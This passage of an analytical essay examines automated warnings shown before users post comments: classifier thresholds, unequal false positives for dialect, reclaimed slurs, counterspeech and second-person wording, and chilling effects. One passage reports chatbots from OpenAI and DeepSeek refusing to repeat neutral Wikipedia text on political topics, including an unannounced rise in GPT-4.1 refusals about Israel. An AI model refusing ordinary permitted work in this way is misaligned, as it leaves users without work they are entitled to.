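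A high threshold also leaves more hateful comments unflagged, and platforms don't reliably deal with them later. Tonneau and colleagues checked the hateful tweets from their random samples five months after posting, and about 80% were still online. Platforms may achieve a better trade-off than the one in the table because they have private classifiers and information about users' past behaviour, but they don't publish the figures needed to check this.

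### Should a warning have a lower threshold than removal?

It seems obvious that platforms should require less certainty to show a warning than to delete a comment. If a warning is wrong, the author can dismiss it in a second or two and post the comment unchanged, whereas someone whose comment is deleted has to appeal, if the platform allows it. The author also has information that the software lacks, such as whether the recipient is a friend or whether the offensive word is a quotation. Warnings also need no staff, whereas Tonneau and colleagues estimate that paying moderators to review enough tweets to cover 80% of the hateful ones in eight languages would cost 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue.

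But a warning's mildness also reduces its benefit, because most people who are warned still post their comment, whereas removal always gets rid of it. The comparison with removal depends on whether using a warning reduces the harm of a mistake more than the benefit of a correct decision.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that losing a legitimate comment is exactly as bad as publishing a hateful one. The platform should then remove a comment if it is more than 50% likely to be hateful. For a warning, let *s* be the share of hateful authors who respond by withdrawing or softening their comment, and *q* the share of legitimate authors who give theirs up. Ignoring the annoyance, the warning does more good than harm if the probability that the comment is hateful is above

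*q* ÷ (*q* + *s*)

In Twitter's trial, about 17% of warnings led to a milder reply or none. If hateful authors responded at that rate and only 5% of legitimate authors gave up, the platform should show a warning whenever the probability that a comment was hateful was above 23%, compared with 50% for removal. If legitimate authors also gave up 17% of the time, the threshold for warnings would rise to 50%. If 25% of them gave up, it would be 60%, and the platform would need to be more certain to warn people than to delete their comments.

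The last possibility is plausible, because considerate people may take even a mistaken warning seriously, while someone who despises an ethnic group may click past it. Katsaros and colleagues don't report how people who wrote harmless replies responded to their warnings, so we can't tell from the trial which of these possibilities is closest to the truth.

Moderators can check a flagged comment before removing it, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend human review because public classifiers make so many mistakes. A warning has to appear within moments of the user pressing the button, which leaves no time for that review, so users see a warning every time the software wrongly flags a comment.

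The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest when ignoring the warning has no consequences. On OpenWeb's sites, the software could still reject the comment, and Instagram's sterner messages threatened the user's account. A legitimate author has more reason to give in to warnings like these, which raises *q*, so the platform should be more certain before showing them.

Wrong warnings also make correct ones less effective. Users in Twitter's trial dismissed a larger share of warnings as they saw more of them, even though 95% of the replies that qualified for a warning were toxic. At the 5% precision in the second row of the *HateDay* table, users would see 19 mistaken hate speech warnings for every correct one and would have good reason to stop reading them.

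## Whose legitimate speech is flagged most?

Classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag comments that contain a reclaimed slur, quote hate speech to challenge it, or, in older systems, merely name a minority group. Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim users probably write more of these comments than most people do, so they may see more mistaken warnings. But researchers have tested this by running classifiers on collections of text, which doesn't show who received warnings.

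### Equal precision can hide unequal treatment

A fair system would interrupt legitimate comments at the same rate whoever wrote them. An auditor tests this by comparing false positive rates between groups of speakers. Comparing precision is not enough, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 120 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 30 | 90 |
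| Legitimate comments flagged | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |

A warning is equally likely to be right in both groups, and the software catches the same share of toxic comments in each. Yet it wrongly interrupts people in group B three times as often. The reason is that the three measures depend on one another:

false positive rate = recall × (toxic comments ÷ legitimate comments) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

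If one group writes more toxic comments for every legitimate one than another group does, an imperfect classifier can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both. The platform has to choose which to equalise. The false positive rate matters most to someone posting a legitimate comment, who shouldn't be interrupted more often because other members of their group are rude.

The total number of warnings is a poor test of bias. Suppose that, in both groups, the software flagged 1% of legitimate comments and still caught 75% of toxic ones. Group A would receive 40 warnings and group B 100, but the difference would come entirely from what the groups wrote.

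### African American English

Much of the concern about unequal errors goes back to two 2019 studies of African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues found that people labelling tweets for research more often marked those with features of the dialect as offensive, and that classifiers learned to do the same. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that the classifiers tended to flag tweets in the dialect as abusive at higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

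At least part of the difference in flagging rates between dialects seems to come from people misreading the dialect. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were less likely to call it offensive. The rest could reflect a real difference in how often people write abuse.

Such misreadings also make the software look more accurate in an audit than it is. Suppose that 40 of group B's 120 "toxic" comments were harmless remarks that the labellers misunderstood, and that the software flagged 30 of them. The audit would still show 75% precision and a 3% false positive rate, but the true figures would be 50% and 5.8%.

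There is less evidence on how language models handle the dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that four models sometimes changed whether they classified a text as hateful when researchers added explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity. How often this happened depended on the ethnicity. This suggests that the models' judgements are unstable, but not necessarily harsher on one group.

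### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use to express pride or solidarity. The same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, which is a problem for software that analyzes only the text.

Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a sexist insult). At least five members of the group targeted by the slur had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to that group. In about 59% of the posts, a majority of these judges found that the slur was used in a reclaimed way.

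Four of the systems were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were moderation tools (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Neither type was consistently better. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, after the researchers had given them definitions. Perspective was among the weakest.

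WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so this isn't a fair test of its intended use. The result does show what could happen if a publisher used WildGuard to trigger warnings on comments.

The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. On the n-word, only Llama 3 agreed with the community more often than chance, and only slightly (0.04). LlamaGuard 3 flagged posts containing the n-word or the f-word at especially high rates, even when the use was reclaimed. The audit appeared in November 2026, but the models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

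Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts, which combines precision and recall, rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so the researchers couldn't steer them this way.

A higher score didn't always mean that a model was better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 on derogatory ones. On posts containing the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, so a site using it would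 show fewer wrong warnings but miss more abuse.

For the models that write out their answers, the new prompt also included an instruction to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. The original prompt didn't mention the author, so some of the improvement may have come from this added information.

### Disagreement within communities

The 300 posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI. The sample was small and unusual. Annotators decided whether each slur was reclaimed and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the community and then if the author was an outsider.

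| | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the slur was reclaimed | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Agreement on whether it was derogatory | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Perspective's average distance from annotators, author in the community | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Perspective's average distance from annotators, author an outsider | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

In the first two rows, 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Annotators agreed no more than chance would predict on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so their majority vote is a poor standard for judging classifiers. The low n-word scores in Chance and Chang's audit may therefore reflect uncertain labels as much as bad classifiers.

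Perspective's results are more informative, because the posts and annotators stayed the same and only the imagined author changed. The last two rows give the average gap between Perspective's identity attack score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective in effect scored every use of the word as if an outsider had written it. All 100 n-word posts scored at least 0.40, so a site with a threshold of 0.4 would have warned every author.

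The disagreements between annotators often came from differences in background. One person thought a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word, because they associated it with gay men who aren't trans. Perspective also made some simpler mistakes, such as giving a high identity attack score to a remark that smoking 20 cigarettes at once was insane, because the writer had used the British slang word for cigarettes.

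### Mentioning a minority group

A classifier can flag a comment that contains no slur. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They used English data sets that people had already labelled, some for toxicity and others for hate speech. The table gives the false positive rates on two of these data sets.

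| Service | Longer news comments | Short posts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% |

These rates would be lower at a higher threshold, and Perspective had an advantage on the news comments because Jigsaw had published that data set. The differences between groups are more informative. In a third data set, 200 of 400 sentences about Jewish people were harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

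Because sentences about one group might be harder to classify than sentences about another, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in each sentence, replacing a majority group with a minority. LGBTQ terms raised scores in every sample and on every service, and the word "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Asian people had a small effect, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

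The researchers also examined a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral or descriptive statements that named a group made up 22% to 53% of the mistakes, depending on the service. Counterspeech, meaning comments that challenge hate speech, made up 6% to 9%, reclaimed slurs up to 10% and dialect 1% to 7%. Even a small share of the mistakes can be a large burden on the people affected if they write only a small share of all comments.

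Newer models seem to have largely stopped treating a group's name as evidence of hate, at least in simple sentences. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences that repeat the same wording for seven different groups (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). False positives appeared to differ between groups in the full test, but most of the differences disappeared when only the group's name varied. The apparent differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the full test includes for only some groups.

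This is good evidence that the shortcut has weakened, although HateCheck has been public since 2021 and its sentences may have been in the models' training data. However, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations tended to describe the statements as personal dislike. A site using either model would show warnings less reliably for hateful comments about women than for those about other groups.

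### Quoting hate in order to answer it

People who argue against hate speech often have to repeat some of it. A reply might begin, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", and software that reacts to the quoted claim will flag the rebuttal. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several systems on counterspeech that experts had written to answer hateful statements. Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21% of the replies, and GPT-4, then among the best language models, wrongly flagged 9%.

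The rate of wrong flags also depended on whom the writer was defending. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews and 9% of replies to hatred of people of colour, but only about 1% of replies defending women or migrants. If live classifiers have similar error rates, people who answer antisemites will get mistaken warnings more often than people who answer sexists.

Quotation marks didn't seem to prevent flagging. GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of the others. The percentages imply that only seven of the 90 replies had quotation marks, though, so the difference could be chance. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, also found that language models mislabelled quotations and news-style reports as antisemitic. Some models flagged a misspelling of "likes" that resembled a slur.

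### The choice of model

A commenter's chance of a mistaken warning also depends on which classifier the site uses. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content. In Hartmann and colleagues' test, Google's service flagged 58% of harmless news comments, while Perspective flagged 3%. Two sites with the same rules could therefore treat the same person very differently, and they may not know which groups their classifiers' mistakes affect most.

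Changing models can also shift errors onto people nobody thought to check. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human ratings of 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

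Haiku flagged far more comments than the human raters did, so a stricter threshold would reduce these numbers, but it wouldn't remove the bias. When Yue and Vance made each of seven models flag only as many comments as the raters had, non-toxic comments with at least four such words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none.

This matters for warnings because platforms show many of them on replies, and replies usually address someone. In Yue and Vance's data, 23% of non-toxic comments that started a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. People who take part in long exchanges would see more mistaken toxicity warnings than people who comment once, whatever their race or religion.

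### Language and political views

Researchers have tested classifiers far more in English than in other languages, and Hartmann and colleagues note that classifiers often do worse outside English. Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective performed much worse in Turkish than in French, although hateful tweets were about as common in both samples. To catch the same share of hate, a site would have to interrupt more legitimate comments in Turkish. Offering warnings in only a few languages, as YouTube does, avoids interrupting legitimate comments in other languages but leaves abuse in them uninterrupted too.

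Political bias in the warnings is harder to establish. If one party's supporters receive more warnings, the software may be misclassifying their opinions, or they may be writing more insults. Group B in the invented example could be a party whose supporters are ruder on average. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a random sample of comments from both sides and labellers who didn't know which party each author supported. The labellers should also have varied politics, since their views could affect what they find offensive.

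None of the studies described here tested how moderation systems treat different opinions. The closest is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which tested topics instead. The researchers ran Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, in English and in Chinese translation, through OpenAI's moderation service and asked chatbots from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat it. The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts.

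DeepSeek often refused topics sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems did not. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel, without any announcement from OpenAI. These were refusals to repeat articles, not warnings about comments, but they show that software can react to a political subject even when the wording is neutral, and that its behaviour can change from one month to the next. A warning system that did the same would affect people who mainly discuss that subject, whichever side they took.

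### Remedies and their costs

Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving classifiers more context, such as who is speaking to whom and what the discussion is about. But when Yue and Vance gave Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, its bias against deep replies got worse. It overstated the rise in toxicity by 1.59 percentage points for each further level of reply, compared with 1.29 without that context.

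Telling a model what to look for has worked better. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 an explanation of the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, along with some examples, and prompted it to reason step by step. Its false positives on counterspeech fell by 83%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell by only 3%. Patel and colleagues improved antisemitism detection by prompting models to check for quotations, news reports and attempts to raise awareness. Giving the models a longer definition with examples didn't reliably help.

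However, hateful users can exploit the exception, for example by presenting an ethnic insult as a quotation and adding a token objection. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that their method might let such content through. That risk is more acceptable for a warning than for a system that removes hate speech, since a determined author can ignore a warning anyway.

Text alone can't reveal whether someone who writes a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it targets. A platform could ask, but users would have to disclose their race or sexuality to avoid being interrupted. This would burden the people whom the software already misjudges, and it could be dangerous for someone who isn't openly gay. Other users could lie. The platform could instead infer identity from profiles and contacts, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. The results of *Who Speaks Matters*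 also suggest that a model might use information about identity badly.

A purely statistical remedy has the same difficulty. In the invented example, the platform could raise the threshold for group B until the group's false positive rate fell from 3% to 1%. The platform would have to know who belonged to group B, and it would miss more of that group's toxic comments. If many of those comments targeted other members of the group, the people the change was meant to help would also lose some protection.

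Personal settings could let users avoid repeated mistaken warnings without disclosing an identity. Someone who often uses a reclaimed slur, for instance, could turn off warnings for that word, although racists could do the same. Settings for readers have a different drawback. Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to a filter for the n-word because it would be a particular problem for African Americans who use the word in a reclaimed way.

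Communities could also write their own rules. A forum for Black users might set its software not to warn about the n-word, without needing information about individual members. Chance and Chang recommend giving communities a say in moderation policy and sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. There is no time for human review before a warning appears, so in practice a site would have to exclude such words from its warnings and accept that some hateful uses will not trigger one.

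This is easier in a forum with a clear membership than on a network that everyone shares. But even the members of a small forum may disagree on a rule. An LGBTQ forum, for example, would have to decide what to do about the f-slur when some gay members use it affectionately and some trans members feel it isn't theirs to reclaim.

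## Do warnings make people hold back legitimate comments?

Warnings probably make some people drop harmless comments, but researchers haven't measured how often. Twitter's trial found no significant change in the total number of replies, so warnings are unlikely to make people post much less overall. By a rough estimate, users in that trial cancelled about 960 harmless replies in six weeks. Abuse also drives people out of discussions, and a warning that prevents some of it could bring them back, but no trial has measured that either. Nearly all of this evidence concerns toxic or rule-breaking comments in general, not hate speech specifically.

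### Fear of a penalty or fear of disapproval

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful or permitted speech because they fear a penalty, disapproval or being watched. Legal scholars have concentrated on penalties. The standard account, Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), treats chilling as a form of deterrence. Courts make mistakes, rules are imprecise and defending a lawsuit is expensive, so even someone who is sure that a statement is lawful has to consider the chance that a court will disagree. Roughly, a rational speaker stays silent if that chance, multiplied by the harm from losing, outweighs the value of speaking. Schauer didn't object to deterring unlawful speech, which he called benign deterrence.

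By this reasoning, a warning that users can dismiss should deter few legitimate comments, because users have no penalty to fear. It should deter more if users suspect that the platform will penalize them for ignoring it. Instagram, for example, told some users that it might investigate whether to delete their accounts. Even when a warning contains no threat, users may not know whether the platform records their dismissals.

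*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) argues that fear of punishment explains too little about why people hold back, because people often don't know what the law says and studies of deterrence tend to find weak effects. When people are unsure how to act, they conform to what others do or approve of. Penney draws on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved, though it only appeared to move. People gave varying answers when alone. In groups of three they converged on a shared answer, and they kept to it when later tested alone. Penney concludes that chilling effects change what people say as well as silencing them.

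If he is right, even a warning without a penalty could have a considerable effect, because it concerns the user's own words, appears just as they are about to post and suggests that other people would disapprove. Many users would then tone down a harmless comment rather than cancel it.

Penney also reports a survey that asked people how they would react to several situations. A law against online harassment discouraged them least, surveillance by a government or company discouraged them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally discouraged them most. A pre-posting warning is also personal, but it has no legal force, so the survey doesn't show how much it would discourage people.

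In Twitter's trial, users edited or cancelled 31% of flagged replies, although the warning mentioned no penalty. That fits Penney's account better than Schauer's, but many of these users may have agreed that their replies were rude. A better test would show some users a plain warning and others the same warning with a threat of action against their account. If fear of a penalty matters most, the second group should drop many more harmless comments. None of the trials described so far made this comparison.

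### Four ways to lose legitimate speech

A mistaken warning can lead to four kinds of loss, and the existing trials were poorly designed to detect most of them.

| Loss | Invented example | What existing trials could detect |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless comment cancelled | A woman quotes a slur that a stranger shouted at her, then deletes the reply | Twitter counted cancelled replies but didn't report how many were harmless |
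| A harmless comment blunted | "The minister lied" becomes "The minister was mistaken" | Twitter compared original and edited replies, but only for how offensive they were |
| A topic avoided later | A man stops replying to posts about racism | Twitter and Reddit counted later activity but not its subject |
| A user who leaves | A regular commenter stops visiting the site | Twitter, OpenWeb and Reddit could detect many departures, but not whether a mistaken warning had caused them |

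The best evidence is on whether warnings drive people away, and it is fairly reassuring. OpenWeb found that users in its warned group were slightly more likely to return. In the Reddit experiment on Post Guidance, guidance made no clear difference to how often people visited. But most people in these groups had not received a mistaken warning, so the averages would barely change if a few wrongly warned users left.

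After a warning, 12% of users at OpenWeb and about 20% at McClatchy's newspapers gave up on their comment. These figures are harder to interpret. Some of these users abandoned an abusive comment, which was the aim, but others may have abandoned a reasonable one that the software had misjudged. Neither company published figures separating the two groups.

When people weaken a legitimate comment after a warning, the loss is probably the easiest kind to overlook, because the comment still appears and its author still counts as a participant. OpenWeb's staff had to read the edits to notice that the comment about Chinese trade had lost some of its argument.

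### What Twitter's unchanged total rules out

The best evidence against a large chilling effect is the total number of replies in Twitter's trial. Control users sent about 199 replies on average, and warned users sent 2.68 more, a difference that could be due to chance. Katsaros and colleagues conclude that a warning can reduce offensive replies without necessarily "silencing" people, and they criticise the idea that platforms must choose between moderation and free speech.

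The total does rule out some of the more alarming possibilities. If warnings had made users 5% less active, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. But the number of replies varies so much between users that smaller losses could go unnoticed. The standard error of the difference was 2.50 replies per user, which gives a 95% interval of

2.68 ± 1.96 × 2.50, or from −2.2 to +7.6 replies per user

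The lower end of the range is a loss of about 1.1% of replies, or 240,000 across the warned group. The data would still be consistent with about 1,200 of the 109,501 warned users having stopped replying altogether.

A count of replies also can't show whose opinions disappeared. If some gay users stopped replying after mistaken warnings about a reclaimed slur, while sports fans replied slightly more often, the total could stay the same even though the discussion had lost those gay users. A user could also stop arguing about immigration and write just as many replies about television. Katsaros and colleagues measured participation, which is a reasonable first check, but people can keep participating while avoiding the subjects they care about most.

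### An estimate of the harmless replies lost

Warned users wrote 212,848 eligible replies, of which about 10,600 were harmless if the 5% error rate from Twitter's earlier check held during the trial. Users cancelled 9% of all the replies that triggered a warning, so:

212,848 × 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ 960 harmless replies cancelled

The calculation assumes that people who wrote harmless replies cancelled them as often as everyone else did. They could have cancelled less often, since someone who knows that a comment is a joke between friends may dismiss the warning, or more often if they were unsure of their audience.

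The 5% is uncertain too, so the next table varies both numbers.

| Share of flagged replies that were harmless | 2% cancelled | 9% cancelled | 25% cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 960 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 430 | 1,900 | 5,300 |

All of these figures are slightly too high if some flagged replies got no warning because of the limit of two a day. They are also too high if people cancelled a reply and then made the same point in another.

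Besides cancelling legitimate replies, users may soften them or never write them. Users edited 8% of flagged replies to make them milder. If they edited harmless replies at the same rate, they softened about 850 of them. After their first flagged reply, warned users also composed about 13,200 fewer flagged replies than control users did. If 5% of those would have been harmless, another 660 legitimate replies were never written. Together with the cancellations, that makes about 2,500 harmless replies affected, still assuming that warnings had the same effect on harmless and toxic replies.

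The reply total could have hidden a loss about fifty times as large as even the largest figure in the table. The trial's main result can't reveal this loss either, and counts it as a benefit, because when a user cancelled a harmless reply that the classifier had flagged, Twitter recorded one fewer offensive reply.

A total of 960 cancelled replies would average fewer than one for every hundred warned users, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly because classifiers misjudge some groups more than others. If half of the cancelled harmless replies came from a group that made up 5% of users, its members would lose such replies at 19 times the rate of everyone else.

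### People who answer abuse

The estimate leaves out people who reply angrily to an attack. If someone posts a racist remark and one of its targets replies, "You're a pathetic bigot," most annotators would call the reply toxic, so a warning on it would count as correct. Yet many people would think the target was entitled to say it.

Twitter's design made this problem worse because only replies could trigger a warning. Someone who replied angrily to a racist tweet might be warned when the person who posted it was not, and might reasonably conclude that Twitter had taken the attacker's side. Katsaros and colleagues recognise that users who felt they were defending themselves might see the warning as unjustified and obstructive. They didn't ask warned users about this, but they recommend interviews to find out.

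Such replies could easily outnumber the plain mistakes. If one in ten of the toxic replies answered an attack, and users cancelled 9% of those, then users cancelled about 1,800 replies written in self-defence, nearly twice the estimate for harmless ones. The one in ten is only an assumption. Twitter's annotators saw the tweet that each reply was answering, so Twitter could have asked them whether that tweet was also abusive.

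Some people who cancel an insulting reply to abuse are glad afterwards that they didn't escalate the quarrel. Most of the users surveyed about ConvoWizard said that it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But those users had volunteered to install a tool that warned them about tense discussions, unlike someone who has just been insulted because of their religion and gets advice on staying calm that they didn't ask for.

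### Drafts that nobody was meant to see

To warn people about a comment, a platform must examine it before publication. Twitter examined the text when the user pressed the button, after they had decided to send it. Software that checks text while people type, as in the keyboard study, also examines the "phantom messages" they never meant to send.

Penney's account suggests that this kind of checking could inhibit people even if it never leads to a warning. He cites scholars who argue that people need some privacy for emotional release, and experiments in which reminding people that someone might be watching made them conform more. In one experiment, published by Elizabeth Stoycheff in 2016, participants read terms of agreement saying that their online activities could be monitored. Those who thought their political opinions were outside the mainstream became less willing to express them.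 If draft scanning worked the same way, it would mainly discourage people with unpopular views, whether or not their comments were rude.

Where the software runs and what happens to the text both matter. Warner and colleagues cite a study of German citizens who accepted the scanning of content on people's own devices only to detect serious crimes, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Most objections to such scanning concern reports to the police or the platform. Warner and colleagues point out that a kindness prompt doesn't need to report anyone. A classifier that runs entirely on the phone and stores nothing would avoid much of the problem, but their own prototype had to send the text to Perspective, an online service, for scoring.

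Users can't easily check whether a platform keeps their drafts after promising not to, and some already distrust how companies handle their data. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a chapter of a later book by Penney, cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. A quarter said the scandal had led them to censor their posts on Facebook, and 19% said they posted less. These are self-reports after a notorious privacy breach, so they don't indicate how many people would react to an ordinary warning.

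### What people do after automated notices

Nobody has followed people who received a mistaken warning before posting, so the nearest evidence comes from automated notices about material already online. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) studied 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received a takedown notice from copyright enforcement software. On average, the accounts sent fewer tweets after the notice, and their daily tweeting, which had been increasing, began to decline.

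This is good evidence that an automated message can reduce how much people post. It is weaker evidence of a loss of legitimate speech, because these results measure the number of tweets, not their content, and some of the missing tweets may have infringed copyright. The study compared the same accounts before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. According to Lumen, a database of takedown notices, the accounts received their notices in January and February 2020, so the start of the pandemic may also have affected what people posted in the following weeks. A takedown notice is also a legal threat, so on either Schauer's or Penney's account it should deter people more than a message they can dismiss.

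Not knowing how an automated system works can itself discourage people. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)*, a summary of a survey of people who publish fan works, reports that about 75% were unfamiliar with the American law behind takedown notices. Most still saw that law or YouTube's copyright-matching software as an obstacle to their creativity. The summary attributes this partly to how opaque the system is, and a warning that doesn't explain what was wrong with a comment is opaque in the same way.

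Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined a much larger set of notices, 11.8 million messages telling Reddit users that moderators had removed their posts. They calculated the probability that each user had begun to self-censor, which they defined as an unusually large drop in posting. The average probability was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for formatting errors.

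Users were most likely to withdraw after a notice from an account shared by a team of moderators, less likely after one from a moderator's personal account, and least likely after one from a bot. The difference between bots and people was largest for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people take a bot's message less personally. If so, an automated warning may be less intimidating than the same words from a person.

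But Zhou and colleagues didn't assign the notices at random, and they counted anyone who posted much less, for any reason, as self-censoring. That would include a user who came to a forum to ask one question and then lost interest. It would also include a spammer who gave up, which is little loss to free expression.

Some withdrawal may also be temporary. In a study of Facebook comments, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), automatic deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking by first-time offenders but only a temporary one on how much they posted. A dismissible warning is milder than a deletion, so it seems less likely to silence people for long. But the study measured people who had broken the rules, and someone wrongly accused might be more resentful and slower to return.

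### Hate also silences people

Abuse silences its targets, so platforms can't avoid chilling effects simply by not intervening. In *Fear and Free Speech*, Norton (2025) argues that people who fear violence from a speaker say less or express themselves differently, just as people who fear government punishment do. Penney expects persistent personal abuse to be among the strongest causes of silence, because it targets a particular person and can make them fear immediate harm.

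*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* gives the novelist Stephanie Feldman as one example. Someone opened a Twitter account in her name and made her appear to support the killing of white men. She received threats and hate mail daily for months, began to censor her writing and withdrew from social media. She was also afraid to promote a book she had edited.

One case can't show how common this is. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2020 Pew survey in which 41% of American adults reported experiencing online harassment, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them then said less. The experiment on 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science forum provides better evidence. According to the published study's title, posting the rules prevented harassment and increased participation. People may have felt safer joining in, or the rules may have shown newcomers what they could write.

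Of the laws in Penney's survey, one against online harassment discouraged people least, and many participants said it would have a beneficial effect. A rule against abuse can therefore encourage speech as well as deter it. However, participants were answering about a hypothetical law, and a warning that most users dismiss protects the targets of abuse much less than a law would.

Twitter's trial suggests that warnings would reduce abuse only slightly. A journalist who normally receives 50 offensive replies a week would receive about 47 if everyone who wrote to her could see the warning and it worked as well as in the trial. Three fewer insults seem unlikely to persuade many people to return to a site they had left. Warnings also work poorly on attackers who mean what they write, as Feldman's impersonator clearly did. The benefit might be greater for people deciding whether to join a discussion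 that is merely bad-tempered, since a single insult can put them off.

Even a small increase in replies from people who would otherwise have stayed silent could offset the estimated losses. About 960 more would match the number of cancelled replies, though not replace their content. The trial couldn't detect such a gain because Twitter counted replies only from people who had themselves written something offensive. This excluded targets who had written nothing offensive or had already stopped writing.

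### A trial that could measure both effects

To measure both effects, a platform would have to assign whole communities to the experiment as well as individual users. Suppose that it has 400 separate discussion forums. In 200 of them, chosen at random, half of the users can see warnings. In the other 200, nobody can. Two comparisons then answer different questions:

- **Effect on speakers.** Within the first 200 forums, researchers compare users who can see warnings with users who can't. Both groups read the same discussions, so the main difference between them is the warning.
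- **Effect on everyone else.** Researchers compare users who can't see warnings in the first 200 forums with users in the other 200. None of these people see a warning, but those in the first 200 forums should read and receive fewer insults. If they write more, the milder discussion has probably encouraged them.

The second comparison should include people who had received abuse before the trial and people who read the forum but had stopped commenting. Volunteers could state their religion, ethnicity or sexuality in a confidential survey, so researchers could see whether the groups most often attacked became more active.

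Human raters would label a random sample of comments from every group as hateful, toxic but not hateful, or harmless, without knowing who had seen a warning. They would also label flagged drafts, including cancelled ones, and compare each edited comment with its original draft to check whether it still made the author's point. Labelling comments by topic would show whether people began to avoid particular topics. The researchers should keep counting for several months, because someone who leaves for good loses much more than someone who leaves for a week.

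A study could measure cancellations with a manageable number of drafts. If people cancel 9% of harmless flagged drafts, about 790 such drafts would be enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At Twitter's error rate, raters would need to read about 16,000 flagged drafts to find that many. Users in Twitter's trial wrote more than 13 times as many flagged drafts. The effect on targets would be much harder to detect, because it is probably small and forums differ greatly.

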